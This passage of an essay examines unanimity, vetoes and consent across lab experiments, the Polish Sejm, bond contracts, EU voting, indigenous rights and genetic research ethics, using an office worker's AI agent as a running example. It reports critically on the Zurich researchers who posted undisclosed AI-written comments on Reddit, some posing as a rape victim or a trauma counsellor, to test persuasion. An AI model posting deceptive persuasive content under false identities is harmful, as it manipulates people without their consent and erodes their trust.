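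The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had predicted that requiring unanimity would lead juries to convict more innocent people. Under that rule, a juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose each juror's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and a member of a six-person jury has evidence of innocence. If the other five vote to convict because their evidence points to guilt, the odds that the defendant is guilty are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. She should vote to convict, despite her own evidence. But if the other jurors reason in the same way, she can infer less from their votes about the evidence they saw.

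Many jurors did vote against their own evidence, but juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Unanimity protected innocent defendants even though it required only the jurors to agree.

### A veto and a way to disagree without using it

Unanimity has another drawback when people share a goal, because nobody can express a doubt without blocking the plan. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compares unanimity with a rule that lets each person vote for the proposal, vote against it, or veto it. The proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it.

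The 864 participants, recruited in Bonn, played in groups of nine and couldn't talk to each other. A computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar, and each player saw one ball drawn from it. The blue jar held 70 per cent blue balls and the red jar 70 per cent red balls. The group then voted on which jar it was, with red as the default. Everyone earned 100 points if the group was right and 10 if it was wrong. Players took home about €13 on average after 50 rounds.

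In another version, 99 per cent of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30 per cent of those in the red jar were red. A single red ball therefore made the red jar more likely than the blue jar, even if all eight other players had seen blue balls. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of the rounds.

| Rule | Both colours equally reliable | One red ball decisive |
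|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

When both colours were equally reliable, unanimity led to three times as many mistakes as majority rule with a veto. Under unanimity, nearly half the players who saw a red ball blocked the blue jar, about twice as many as the theory predicts. When the veto was a separate choice, only 2 per cent of players who saw a red ball used it. When one red ball was decisive, 84 per cent used the veto, and the difference between the two rules could have been due to chance. The results support the theoretical argument in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) that groups can do better without giving up anyone's veto.

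The labels on the buttons also affected the results. In one version of the veto rule, players could choose "blue", "abstain" or "red", and choosing "red" was a veto. The rule worked as before, but when the colours were equally reliable, 28 per cent of those who saw a red ball now vetoed, and groups made mistakes 36.3 per cent of the time.

When the office worker's agent asks her colleagues about the file store, it could offer a third reply besides "yes" and "no", such as "I think this is a mistake, but you may go ahead". Without it, a colleague with a mild doubt may block the plan without meaning to. Someone who chooses the third reply, understanding what it means, has consented without approving. The experiment can't show how often people would choose it when they have something of their own to protect, because all nine players wanted the same result.

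### Buying land from two owners

*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017) tests a land purchase in which the buyer needs two neighbouring plots and gains nothing from one alone. Each owner knows only the value of her own plot. The buyer makes offers over several rounds, the owners accept or refuse, and each round of delay reduces everyone's earnings.

Economists usually blame owners who hold out when such deals fail, but the buyer also has a reason to risk failure. If he can make only one offer, the pair of plots is worth *V* to him, and an owner's value is equally likely to be anything from *a* up to some maximum, his most profitable offer to each owner is

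(*V* + *a*)/3.

Suppose two owners each value their plot at between $100,000 and $200,000, and the two plots together are worth $350,000 to a buyer. The buyer should then offer each owner $150,000. Both will accept only one time in four, although the plots are worth more to the buyer than to the owners seven times in eight.

The results support this. Delays and failed deals cost participants 18.8 per cent of the possible gains, partly because of low offers. Winn and McCarter (2016), in a working paper also called *Who's Holding Out?*, found that 60 per cent of buyers' final offers were below the most profitable level, and that owners refused profitable offers in 23 per cent of cases.

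Letting the buyer force a sale didn't help. Participants then lost 19.4 per cent of the possible gains, because both sides spent money trying to influence the official price and some owners had to sell land they valued more than the buyer did. Letting the buyer purchase a less valuable plot elsewhere worked better. In the working paper, this cut the loss from 18.1 to 11.5 per cent and almost eliminated failed deals, while every owner kept the right to refuse.

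The office worker might likewise find it easier to get agreement if her agent had a second plan that involved fewer people. But every plot in these experiments had a fixed monetary value, so we can learn little from the results about owners like the holdouts in Cheshire.

### Accepting a decision after losing

*AI and Collective Decisions* describes an attempt to use AI to increase *losers' consent*, the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate.

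The researchers paid 181 people in the United States $10 an hour to vote on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The software always announced a decision that went against the participant's vote. Before seeing the decision, about half the participants explored a display of other people's likely views and listened to recordings of those people talking about their lives. An AI interviewer had recorded them in 45-minute conversations. About half the participants had given such an interview themselves.

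Among participants who hadn't given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and improved understanding of how the group had reached it. It also raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34 standard deviations, though this result is less certain. The display had no clear effect on which policies people supported.

For people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, the method may be less effective for people who care more about the outcome.

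The researchers also staged the decisions by selecting profiles so that the crowd appeared to disagree with each participant. The display therefore increased trust in majorities that the researchers had arranged. This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but the result shows that people can come to trust a decision that doesn't deserve it.

Accepting a decision afterwards is different from permitting it beforehand. If a man takes his neighbour's car without asking and she later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, but he still took it without permission. The participants had voted against the proposals' outcomes, and accepting those outcomes later didn't turn their votes into permission. One participant was acquiescing when he explained why he would comply: "I might not agree with it, but if you don't have a choice".

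The study also used a language model to predict from the interviews whether people would support each proposal, and the model was right 82 per cent of the time. If the office worker's agent predicted her colleagues' answers that accurately instead of asking them, it would be wrong for about 180 of the 1,000. Even if all its predictions were correct, the agent would know only what her colleagues would say if it asked.

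### Larger groups and higher stakes

These experiments don't test the proof that large groups rarely agree when each member's gains and losses are private. Miller and Vanberg's students all knew how much money there was to share, and Winn and McCarter's buyers faced only two owners. We also can't simply extrapolate from groups of seven to much larger groups. If 99 people each accepted a proposal with probability 0.91, independently, they would all accept only about one time in 11,000. The odds would be better if people tended to refuse the same bad proposals, or if proposals could be revised, but results from groups of seven can't show how much better.

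Experiments with small stakes could overstate or understate how often people would hold out when more money is involved. Someone who might gain thousands of pounds has more reason to hold out than a student bargaining over pennies, but she also has more to lose if the deal fails.

Discussion could also affect the results. Bouton and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv in which discussion before a vote greatly reduced the differences between voting rules. But Miller and Vanberg expect that letting players state their demands before bargaining would cause more delay under unanimity, and millions of people can't all talk to each other.

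Laboratory experiments also leave out people who never agreed to take part. Miller and Vanberg's students had volunteered and heard the rules, and they could leave at any time with £4. Even a student who earned nothing from the bargaining had consented to the game, whereas most people have not consented to the decisions that governments and companies make for them.

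## The record of institutions that required everyone's agreement

Some institutions have required everyone's agreement for decades or even centuries, with armies, debts and land at stake, whereas laboratory volunteers bargain over small sums for an hour or two. Historians and lawyers have documented four cases well: the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, the market for government bonds, the Council of the European Union, and the law on the consent of indigenous peoples.

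### One deputy against the Sejm

The nobles of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth (1569–1795) sent deputies to a parliament called the Sejm. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could end a session by calling out "I do not allow it", a power known as the *liberum veto*, or free veto. Because a session's laws passed or failed together, his objection also cancelled everything the deputies had already agreed.

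About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. Sessions failed more often over time. The table's figures for the first reign come from *The Legislative process at the Sejms during the reign of Jan III* (2021), and those for the last come from the sessions Perłakowski describes in *Between Liberty and Crisis* (2021).

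| King | Sejms | Sejms that passed laws |
|---|---|---|
| Jan III Sobieski (1674–96) | 12 | 6 |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 18 | 8 |
| Augustus III (1734–63) | 14 | 1 |

Some deputies used the veto for private reasons. According to Perłakowski, Kazimierz Pac broke up a session in 1702 after the king passed him over for an office at court. In 1754 the Czartoryski family ended another because they feared it would annul their share of a disputed estate. Foreign governments gained even more from the veto, because an envoy who wanted to stop a law had to bribe only one deputy instead of half the chamber. French diplomats worked for years to make every Sejm under the Saxon kings fail, and Russia wrecked the Sejm of 1744, which was supposed to enlarge the army.

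Historians disagree about how far the liberum veto was to blame. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, traces the harshest verdict to Władysław Konopczyński, whose 1918 book condemned the veto as an anachronism. Michał Dankowski instead blames the nobles, whom he considers short-sighted and politically ignorant. Lewandowska-Malec puts more weight on wars that kings started for dynastic reasons and on the nobles' well-founded fear that kings wanted to make the throne hereditary. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, is more favourable to the Commonwealth's institutions, which he says protected the nobles' freedom and property and accommodated religious differences.

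The best evidence in the rule's favour comes from before 1652, when the Sejm already required general agreement. Lewandowska-Malec cites Janusz Ekes's finding that the overwhelming majority of sessions in that period succeeded. Deputies decided by talking until nobody objected, not by voting. If that failed, they postponed the matter to the next Sejm, looked for a compromise, or passed a law that bound only the districts whose deputies had accepted it.

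In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, objected to extending the session beyond its legal time limit and then left. The speaker treated his objection as binding. Lewandowska-Malec thinks the speaker was wrong to accept an objection from someone who had left, because the others could no longer negotiate with him. From 1666 the speaker had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, while the time allowed for the session kept running.

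Requiring general agreement didn't paralyse the Sejm by itself. The later veto was more destructive because it let one person cancel a whole session's work without having to discuss it. But removing the veto might not have saved the Commonwealth. Russian troops decided the royal election of 1733, and in 1746 the opposition wrecked a session mainly by dragging out the debate. Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler, in *Parliamentarism in Northern and East‑Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century*, attribute the end of both the assembly and the country's independence to foreign invasions. The veto probably made those invasions easier by keeping the army small.

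Deputies could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority. Reforms in the 1760s introduced majority voting on most economic and tax questions, though conservatives with foreign support kept the veto for other matters. Many reformers wanted to modify or replace it, but Lukowski notes in *'Machines of Government'* that their schemes were complicated compared with the veto. The Constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution, so no single deputy could block it. Two years later another confederated Sejm, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, approved the second partition of the country.

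The Sejm treated all its laws as one, so a member who objected to one law had to block them all. An office worker's AI agent would create the same problem if it asked for a single yes to merging folders, deleting old versions and resetting permissions. A colleague who objected only to the deletions would have to block all three.

### Bondholders who refused to take less

A government that can't repay its bonds usually asks the holders to accept less. Gelpern and Gulati report in *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (2006) that until 1997, standard bonds under New York law required every holder's consent to change the main financial terms. One holder's refusal didn't stop the others from accepting a deal. *A People's History of CACs* (2013) explains that each holder could opt out and demand a better deal.

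This makes refusing attractive. Suppose a country owes $1 million to each of 100 holders but can pay only $60 million in all. If everyone accepts 60 cents on the dollar, the money is just enough. If 40 holders refuse and a court makes the country pay them in full, only $20 million remains for the other 60, who get about 33 cents each.

Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of foreign bonds in 2001. According to Brookings' *Revisiting Sovereign Bankruptcy* (2016), it eventually restructured 93 per cent of the debt, but an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott refused its offers and sued. Argentina moved assets out of its creditors' reach and avoided borrowing abroad. A New York court then barred it from paying the holders who had accepted less unless it also paid those who had refused, and in 2014 Argentina defaulted again. When the two sides settled in 2016, Elliott received about $2.4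 billion. *Sovereign Debt Restructurings* (2017) puts this at perhaps three or four times the principal of Elliott's bonds.

Investors in bonds under English law had dealt with this problem much earlier. The International Capital Market Association explains that England lacked a bankruptcy process like the American one, so a few uncooperative creditors could force a company into liquidation even if most preferred to reorganise its debts. Bondholders therefore asked for terms that let a large majority bind everyone, and governments adopted the same terms when they issued bonds in England.

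Kazakhstan issued a bond in New York in 1997 with a *collective action clause*, which let 75 per cent of holders change the payment terms. Hardly anyone noticed. Mexico did the same in 2003, and other countries followed. Clifford Chance's *New ICMA sovereign collective action and pari passu clauses* (2014) describes a later model with three ways to vote, because a country usually has many separate series of bonds.

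| Vote | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Each series separately | usually 75% of that series |
| Two-limb | two thirds of all the bonds, and half of each series |
| Single-limb | 75% of all the bonds together |

Blocking a deal costs more when the holders of all bond series vote together than when each series votes separately. If a country has ten series of $1 billion each, a fund can block the vote in one series by buying just over $250 million of its bonds, which costs about $75 million at 30 cents on the dollar. To block a single vote across all ten series, it needs ten times as much.

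Pooling the votes puts minorities at risk, because holders of nine series could combine to impose a bad deal on the tenth. *The Argentine Collective Action Clause Controversy* (Buchheit and Gulati, 2020) calls this the ganging-up problem. The two-limb vote guards against it by requiring a majority in every series, while the single-limb vote requires the country to offer all holders the same terms or the same choice of terms.

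In 2020 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that recent restructurings had generally been quicker and that more creditors had taken part, mainly because of these clauses. Many of the countries involved had also started negotiating before they defaulted, so the clauses may not fully explain the improvement. *International Financial Architecture and Sovereign Debt Crisis Resolution* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that outcomes have stayed much the same even though the methods of resolving debt crises have changed a great deal, from gunboats to court rulings and collective action clauses.

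Bond clauses that let a 75 per cent majority bind every holder fit a consent constraint better than most majority rules do, because investors accept the procedure when they buy the bond and can buy something else instead. Locke's case for majority rule relies on the consent of a society's founders, who may never have existed. In 2012, however, Greece passed a law that imposed a collective vote on bonds it had already sold under Greek law, so the holders who lost that vote had never agreed to be outvoted.

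### Vetoes in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, passes most laws by *qualified majority*. This usually requires the support of at least 55 per cent of the states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The states must still agree unanimously on most foreign policy, including sanctions, and on taxes, the long-term budget and the admission of new members.

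Nobody can count exactly how often a unanimity rule stops action, because officials may drop a proposal once they know that one government will refuse. The known cases show that a government may block a proposal for unrelated reasons. In 2020 Cyprus held up EU sanctions on Belarus for weeks because it also wanted sanctions on Turkey over gas drilling in the Mediterranean.

At an EU summit in December 2023, Hungary blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. It gave way about seven weeks later. The day before the summit began, the European Commission had released about €10 billion it had been withholding from Hungary over the independence of its courts. Critics suspected the Commission was paying for Hungary's cooperation, but the Commission denied this.

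At the same summit, the leaders wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed this but left the room, which let the other 26 agree without him. Siciński's departure, by contrast, had stopped the Sejm.

The EU treaties also let a state stand aside from a foreign policy decision, which is called *constructive abstention*. A state that abstains with a formal declaration doesn't have to apply the decision, but accepts that the decision commits the Union. If the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails. Austria, Ireland and Malta used this option in 2022, when the EU agreed to finance weapons for Ukraine.

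Constructive abstention is much like letting the office worker's colleagues reply "I think this is a mistake, but you may go ahead". It suits decisions that some states can carry out without the rest, such as buying weapons. It would be less useful for admitting a new member, because the state that objected would still have to share the union with it.

EU governments have also looked for legal powers that don't require unanimity. They used to renew the freeze on Russian central bank assets every six months, and any one of them could have ended it by refusing to renew it. In December 2025 they used an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority, and froze about €210 billion indefinitely despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia.

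Eleven EU states, including France, Germany and Spain, called for wider changes in September 2026. They wrote that without action "we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to explore more majority voting, and they wanted governments to abstain constructively more often and to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes.

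The treaties already allow EU leaders to move many foreign policy decisions, though not military ones, to qualified majority voting. But all 27 governments have to agree to the move, and 16 of them didn't sign the letter. Jan Muś argues in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026) that the veto is a symptom of deeper differences between the member states. If he is right, majority voting could speed up decisions, but the outvoted governments would still have their reasons for objecting, and the EU relies on national governments to carry out much of what it decides.

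### Whether an indigenous people can say no

In the other three cases, a veto protects members of the body that makes the decision. Indigenous peoples have more often been third parties, as when a government licenses a mine on their land. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to four, calls for their *free, prior and informed consent*. This means that they agree without pressure, before the decision, and understanding what is planned.

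The Declaration says nobody may relocate an indigenous people, or store hazardous materials on its land, without its consent. For laws and development projects, it says only that states must consult "in order to obtain" consent, which leaves room for dispute about what happens if the people refuses. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration, partly because they feared a veto over national decisions, but all four later endorsed it. It isn't a binding treaty, but courts and legislatures have used it to interpret or change their own law.

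The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave consent more legal force in *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, also in 2007. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped from slavery and settled in the rainforest, and the court gave them land rights similar to those of indigenous peoples. Suriname had let companies log and mine on their territory without their agreement. The court held that the state must both consult the Saramaka and obtain their consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. For smaller projects, it required consultation, an assessment of the likely damage and a reasonable share of the benefits.

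This requirement, like the one in medicine, is stricter when the effects are greater, so a government that wants the revenue has a reason to say that a project's impact isn't major.

Lawyers still disagree about whether a duty to obtain consent amounts to a veto. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, wrote in 2009 that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples did not create a general veto. He argued that when a project would have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land, there is a presumption that it should not proceed without their consent, and that in some cases this presumption becomes a prohibition. Others reply that if a government may go ahead after a refusal, it has only consulted the people. They are right about what consent means. Anaya's position is still coherent, but it requires consent for some projects and only a serious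 attempt to reach agreement for others.

Indigenous communities have sometimes had real power to refuse. In 2013 India's Supreme Court let village assemblies in the Niyamgiri hills consider whether a bauxite mine would violate their rights, including their right to worship a sacred mountain. All 12 assemblies rejected the mine, and the national government refused permission for it the following year. But the state government had chosen those 12 villages from more than 100 in the area, so if they had said yes, the mine could have gone ahead without the agreement of many other people it affected.

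It can also be unclear who speaks for a people. Suriname objected that the Saramaka's paramount leader had not authorised their case, but the court let it proceed. In a later judgment it added that the Saramaka, not the state, must choose their representatives for each consultation. That rule works only if a people agrees on how to choose. In Canada, the company building the Coastal GasLink pipeline signed agreements with all 20 elected First Nations councils along the route. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en refused to consent, claiming authority over land outside the reserves that the councils govern. Police arrested protesters on the route, the chiefs' supporters blocked railways across Canada in 2020, and the company finished the pipeline.

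In a more recent Canadian case, Kebaowek First Nation challenged the nuclear regulator's approval of a planned disposal site for radioactive waste at Chalk River, near the Ottawa River. In February 2025 a federal judge, Julie Blackhawk, ruled that the regulator had wrongly failed to apply the Declaration. She said that free, prior and informed consent was not a veto but required a deeper process aimed at agreement, and she ordered more consultation. The company responsible for the site appealed.

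Even a full right of refusal would give a veto to the people as a group, not to each member. Members who want the jobs a mine would bring may lose to neighbours who want to protect the river, or the other way round.

### How the rules changed

Of the four, the Sejm stalled most often, and a single refusal did the most damage there. An EU government can usually block only the decision under discussion, and a bondholder's refusal kept only his own bond unchanged. This suggests that a group can give every member a veto and still act if each veto is narrow enough.

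Letting dissenters stand aside also helped, but only where the others could bear the consequences. The early Sejm could pass a law for some districts and not others, and EU states can buy weapons without Ireland. But when bondholders stood aside, they took money the others needed. A people living beside a mine can't stand aside, because the pollution reaches them whether or not they agree.

Poland and the bond market moved to majority rule, and the EU has done so for most of its laws. None of them could easily have made the change by getting everyone who held a veto to agree. The Poles used a confederation, while New York's bond issuers left the old contracts alone and wrote majority voting into new ones. The change is hardest for EU governments, because they must agree unanimously to extend majority voting to foreign policy. The law on indigenous peoples has moved the other way, towards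 requiring more consent from people whom governments used to ignore.

In these cases, historians can't separate the effects of a rule from the circumstances in which a group adopted it. Groups whose members distrust each other are more likely to insist on unanimity, and they might also have failed under majority rule. Some countries might never have joined the EU without a veto over foreign policy. The Sejm's failures became more frequent in the eighteenth century, while Russia and other foreign powers were interfering more in Polish politics.

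A count of blocked decisions also treats every refusal as a loss. The Sejm of 1744 would have strengthened the army if it had not failed, but the villagers of Niyamgiri used their refusal to keep a mine off a mountain they considered sacred. The count also leaves out harmful plans that people never proposed because they expected a veto. To judge whether unanimity did more harm than good, historians would need to know what each blocked proposal would have done and whom it would have affected.

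## Cases in which research needed a community's consent

Indigenous peoples have demanded a say over medical research as well as mining. Researchers normally ask each participant for consent, and for decades most ethics committees required nothing more. But a study of some members of a group can reveal facts about the others, divide families or give outsiders a reason to treat the whole group badly.

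Suppose 50 people in a village of 500 give blood, and the researchers report that two in five villagers carry a gene linked to an illness. Their article names the village but not the donors, so an insurer raises its prices for everyone there, including the 450 villagers who never agreed to the research.

In the early 1970s the US government paid for a programme to test African Americans for the sickle-cell gene. Mitchell and Happe (2000) report in *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research* that the major airlines then grounded or fired employees who carried it, although carriers were unlikely to fall ill. Later, geneticists found that up to 1 per cent of Ashkenazi Jews had a mutation linked to breast cancer. They used tissue that people had given for a different screening programme, and invited the community to take part only after publishing the figure. An employer or insurer who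 read about the study might be wary of all Ashkenazi Jews, including the vast majority without the mutation.

### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In 1991 a group of geneticists proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would collect DNA from peoples around the world to study human evolution and migration. They planned to sample 400 to 500 groups and, according to Brodwin (2005) in *"Bioethics in Action" and Human Population Genetics Research*, to ask between 25 and 150 people in each to donate. The planners were especially interested in small, isolated peoples, whom they called "isolates of historic interest".

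Indigenous organisations began criticising the project in 1993. They complained that nobody had consulted the peoples on the list, and they feared that companies would patent these peoples' genes and that scientists would contradict their accounts of their origins. The US government had already tried to patent a cell line developed from the cells of a Guaymi woman in Panama.

The Human Genome Diversity Project's North American committee responded by writing rules for researchers, the *Proposed Model Ethical Protocol for Collecting DNA Samples* (1998). The rules required researchers to obtain consent from each donor and from the donor's people's own authorities, where that people had any. The project could refuse samples collected in breach of the rules.

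The critics disagreed about whom the project should have asked. One wanted it to get approval from indigenous peoples' organisations and operate under the United Nations. Another recommended a commission representing indigenous nations across the Americas. Such bodies can lobby for hundreds of peoples, but that doesn't mean any of those peoples has authorised them to consent on its behalf.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute says the project was never carried out, largely because of the criticism. In 2002, however, scientists assembled a smaller collection under a similar name from samples that laboratories already held.

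### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, members of the tribe asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was becoming more common among them. The tribal council authorised a genetic study the following year, and by 1994 researchers had taken blood from several hundred people.

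The consent form described a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers had spoken to the donors only about diabetes. They didn't find the genetic link they were looking for. Scientists at Arizona State and elsewhere then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia, but donors said that nobody had made this clear to them. The tribe found out in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, attended a dissertation presentation.

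*Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) reports that an investigation found 23 publications based on the samples, 15 of them unrelated to diabetes. The Havasupai considered the work on inbreeding demeaning and said the findings on migration conflicted with their own history. They banned the university's employees from their land. In 2004, 52 donors sued, and the tribe brought a second lawsuit on behalf of its people. In 2010 the university's governing board settled both lawsuits by paying $700,000, returning the remaining blood and agreeing to a five-year programme on health, education and economic development. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether a tribe has a right to consent separate from its members' rights.

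The researchers had asked both the council and the donors, so the dispute was about what each had permitted. If the council allowed a study of diabetes, a vague phrase on a donor's form couldn't extend the council's permission to a study of schizophrenia. If the donor had heard only about diabetes, the phrase probably didn't extend even her own permission.

Precise consent forms wouldn't have been enough either. In Canada in the 1980s, Nuu-chah-nulth leaders and each blood donor consented in writing to a study of arthritis. The researcher later took the blood to Utah and Oxford, where other scientists used it for different studies. The Nuu-chah-nulth got the samples sent back to Canada in 2004 and set up their own research ethics committee. Kabata credits the case with prompting national guidelines on research with indigenous people.

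### The San code

In February 2010 researchers published genetic data from four San people from Namibia, whose ancestors were hunter-gatherers. All four were over 80 and were the eldest members of their communities. They couldn't read or write, so they gave consent on video. Three universities had approved the study, and Namibia's health ministry had given permission to collect DNA.

The researchers hadn't asked any San organisation. San leaders protested that the researchers should have, and said that the article breached the San's privacy and described them in demeaning terms such as "Bushmen". The researchers replied that the participants had chosen the terms.

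Kabata also reports an objection to the participants' own consent. The researchers explained the study in English, which the four San didn't understand, so they probably didn't know what they were agreeing to. Permission from a San organisation couldn't have made up for that, though an organisation might have insisted on an interpreter.

In 2017 San leaders, working with geneticists, lawyers and ethicists, published the San Code of Research Ethics. Researchers who follow it must treat the San with respect, fairness, care and honesty, and must obtain the community's approval. *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages* describes it as the first code of its kind by an indigenous African group.

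It isn't clear who can give that approval. The San live in several countries, but the South African San Council works only in South Africa. One researcher found that even there, San people make their own decisions without consulting the Council. This weakens the Council's claim to decide who may take part in research, but not the complaint about demeaning language, because an insult to the San also affects those who never recognised the Council.

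### AI comments on a Reddit forum

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with more than 3.8 million members, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Over four months, according to The Decoder, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments to test whether they could change people's minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

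The university had approved the study, but the researchers had not asked the members or the moderators, whose rules banned AI-written comments. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unworkable. They also said they had checked every comment for harm.

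That explains why the researchers didn't label the comments, but not why they couldn't have asked the moderators privately. The moderators said they often helped researchers who approached them first.

Critics said the experiment had manipulated people without their consent. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, thought it had also damaged the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would affect members who never saw the comments, just as the gene study affected villagers who never gave blood.

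The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to oppose publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that after the public criticism, the university promised to investigate and to review how it assessed such studies. The researchers decided not to publish.

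Researchers had other ways to study the question. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, which deceived nobody, although the people who wrote the posts hadn't necessarily agreed to that use either. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive experiments. Researchers could then have replied only to members who consented, but other people would still have read the comments.

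### Consent, consultation and permission to enter

These four communities differ so much that one rule could hardly suit them all. Weijer and Emanuel (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, propose matching protections to types of community. They sort communities into types by the characteristics that matter for research, work out which of these characteristics each possible protection requires, and assign protections to each type accordingly. Under this scheme, researchers should consult some communities and obtain their consent, only consult others, and add no protections for the rest.

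*Community consent* requires somebody entitled to decide for the community. According to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, researchers may have to seek it where a legitimate political authority can speak for the members. The Havasupai have a tribal council, so by this test researchers should ask the council and stop the study if it refuses. Ashkenazi Jews have no common government, and although researchers can consult their many organisations, none can consent for everybody. People who share only a blood type have no representatives for researchers to consult.

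In *community consultation*, researchers ask for the community's views and may change the study in response, but they can go ahead even if people object. *Gatekeeper permission* comes from someone who controls access, such as a hospital manager, who can let researchers onto a ward but can't agree to a blood test on a patient's behalf. Under the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, which covers trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, gatekeepers should not consent for individuals. Researchers need a gatekeeper's permission if the trial may substantially affect the group's interests and the gatekeeper has legitimate authority to make decisions about those interests.

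Namibia's health ministry and the moderators of the Reddit forum were both gatekeepers. The ministry permitted research on the San, but its permission was not the San's consent. The moderators could have kept the experiment off their forum, but allowing it would not have meant that the forum's 3.8 million members had consented.

### Juengst's objections and the replies

In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998), the bioethicist Eric Juengst doubts that group consent can protect anyone in genetic research. He argues that researchers can't ask the group they are studying for consent. That group is a *deme*, a population whose members have children mainly with each other. A deme has no leaders and no moral claims of its own, and nobody knows its boundaries until the research is under way. Researchers must therefore ask a social group, such as a tribe, which may be a poor match for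 the deme.

Social groups also contain smaller groups. In the National Academies' *Human Rights and Human Genetic-Variation Research* (1997), a US committee gave the example of the Nakanai of New Britain, an island in Papua New Guinea. The Nakanai got their name from people who traded with them. They include several groups of villages with different languages and histories, and identify themselves to each other by village and clan. If one village agreed to a study and the rest refused, it isn't obvious whose answer should count.

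Another difficulty is that many members of a community live outside the area where the research is done. Thousands of Ashkenazi Jews around Washington volunteered for a later study of breast cancer, which included community meetings. The people at those meetings couldn't speak for Ashkenazi Jews in London or Tel Aviv, although the findings concerned them too. Refusing also gives a group little protection, since researchers can go to relatives in the next town and publish much the same results.

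Juengst's most worrying objection is that asking for a group's consent may itself do harm. If scientists ask a tribe for permission to study its genes, people may conclude that shared genes are what make it a tribe. That belief encourages the stereotypes that group consent was meant to prevent.

Mitchell and Happe reply by citing anthropologists at the University of Oklahoma, who sought consent from two Native American communities for research on diabetes and prostate cancer. The anthropologists first studied how each community made decisions about health, then held meetings open to every member. To respect religious beliefs, the researchers changed how they drew and stored blood, and both communities then agreed. Community boards could review articles before publication, and any new use of the samples needed tribal permission. Tribal leaders also used their role to stress that social and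 environmental causes of disease mattered as much as genes.

This is a good answer to the worry about stereotypes, because the communities gained some control over how scientists described them. It doesn't solve the problem of boundaries. Both communities had established ways of making decisions, which many groups lack. Juengst's objections are therefore reasons not to require group consent everywhere, but they don't justify bypassing an existing tribal council.

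Ignoring members who live elsewhere would also let researchers avoid seeking the community's consent by recruiting those members. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* quotes a complaint by Tsosie and colleagues that researchers recruit indigenous people in cities without consulting their tribes. Each recruit may consent freely, but in a small community one person's genome can reveal much about everyone else.

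### What current rules require

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research, has covered communities more fully since its 2024 revision. It calls on researchers to involve participants and their communities before, during and after a study, including in its design, but it doesn't give communities a general power to refuse. Researchers may consult community representatives, but they may not enrol anyone capable of consenting who hasn't freely agreed.

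The current guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), issued in 2016, call for researchers to engage with communities early and throughout the research. Where custom requires a researcher to get permission from a chief or council of elders before approaching anyone, the guidelines require the researcher to respect that custom, but the permission never replaces the individual's consent.

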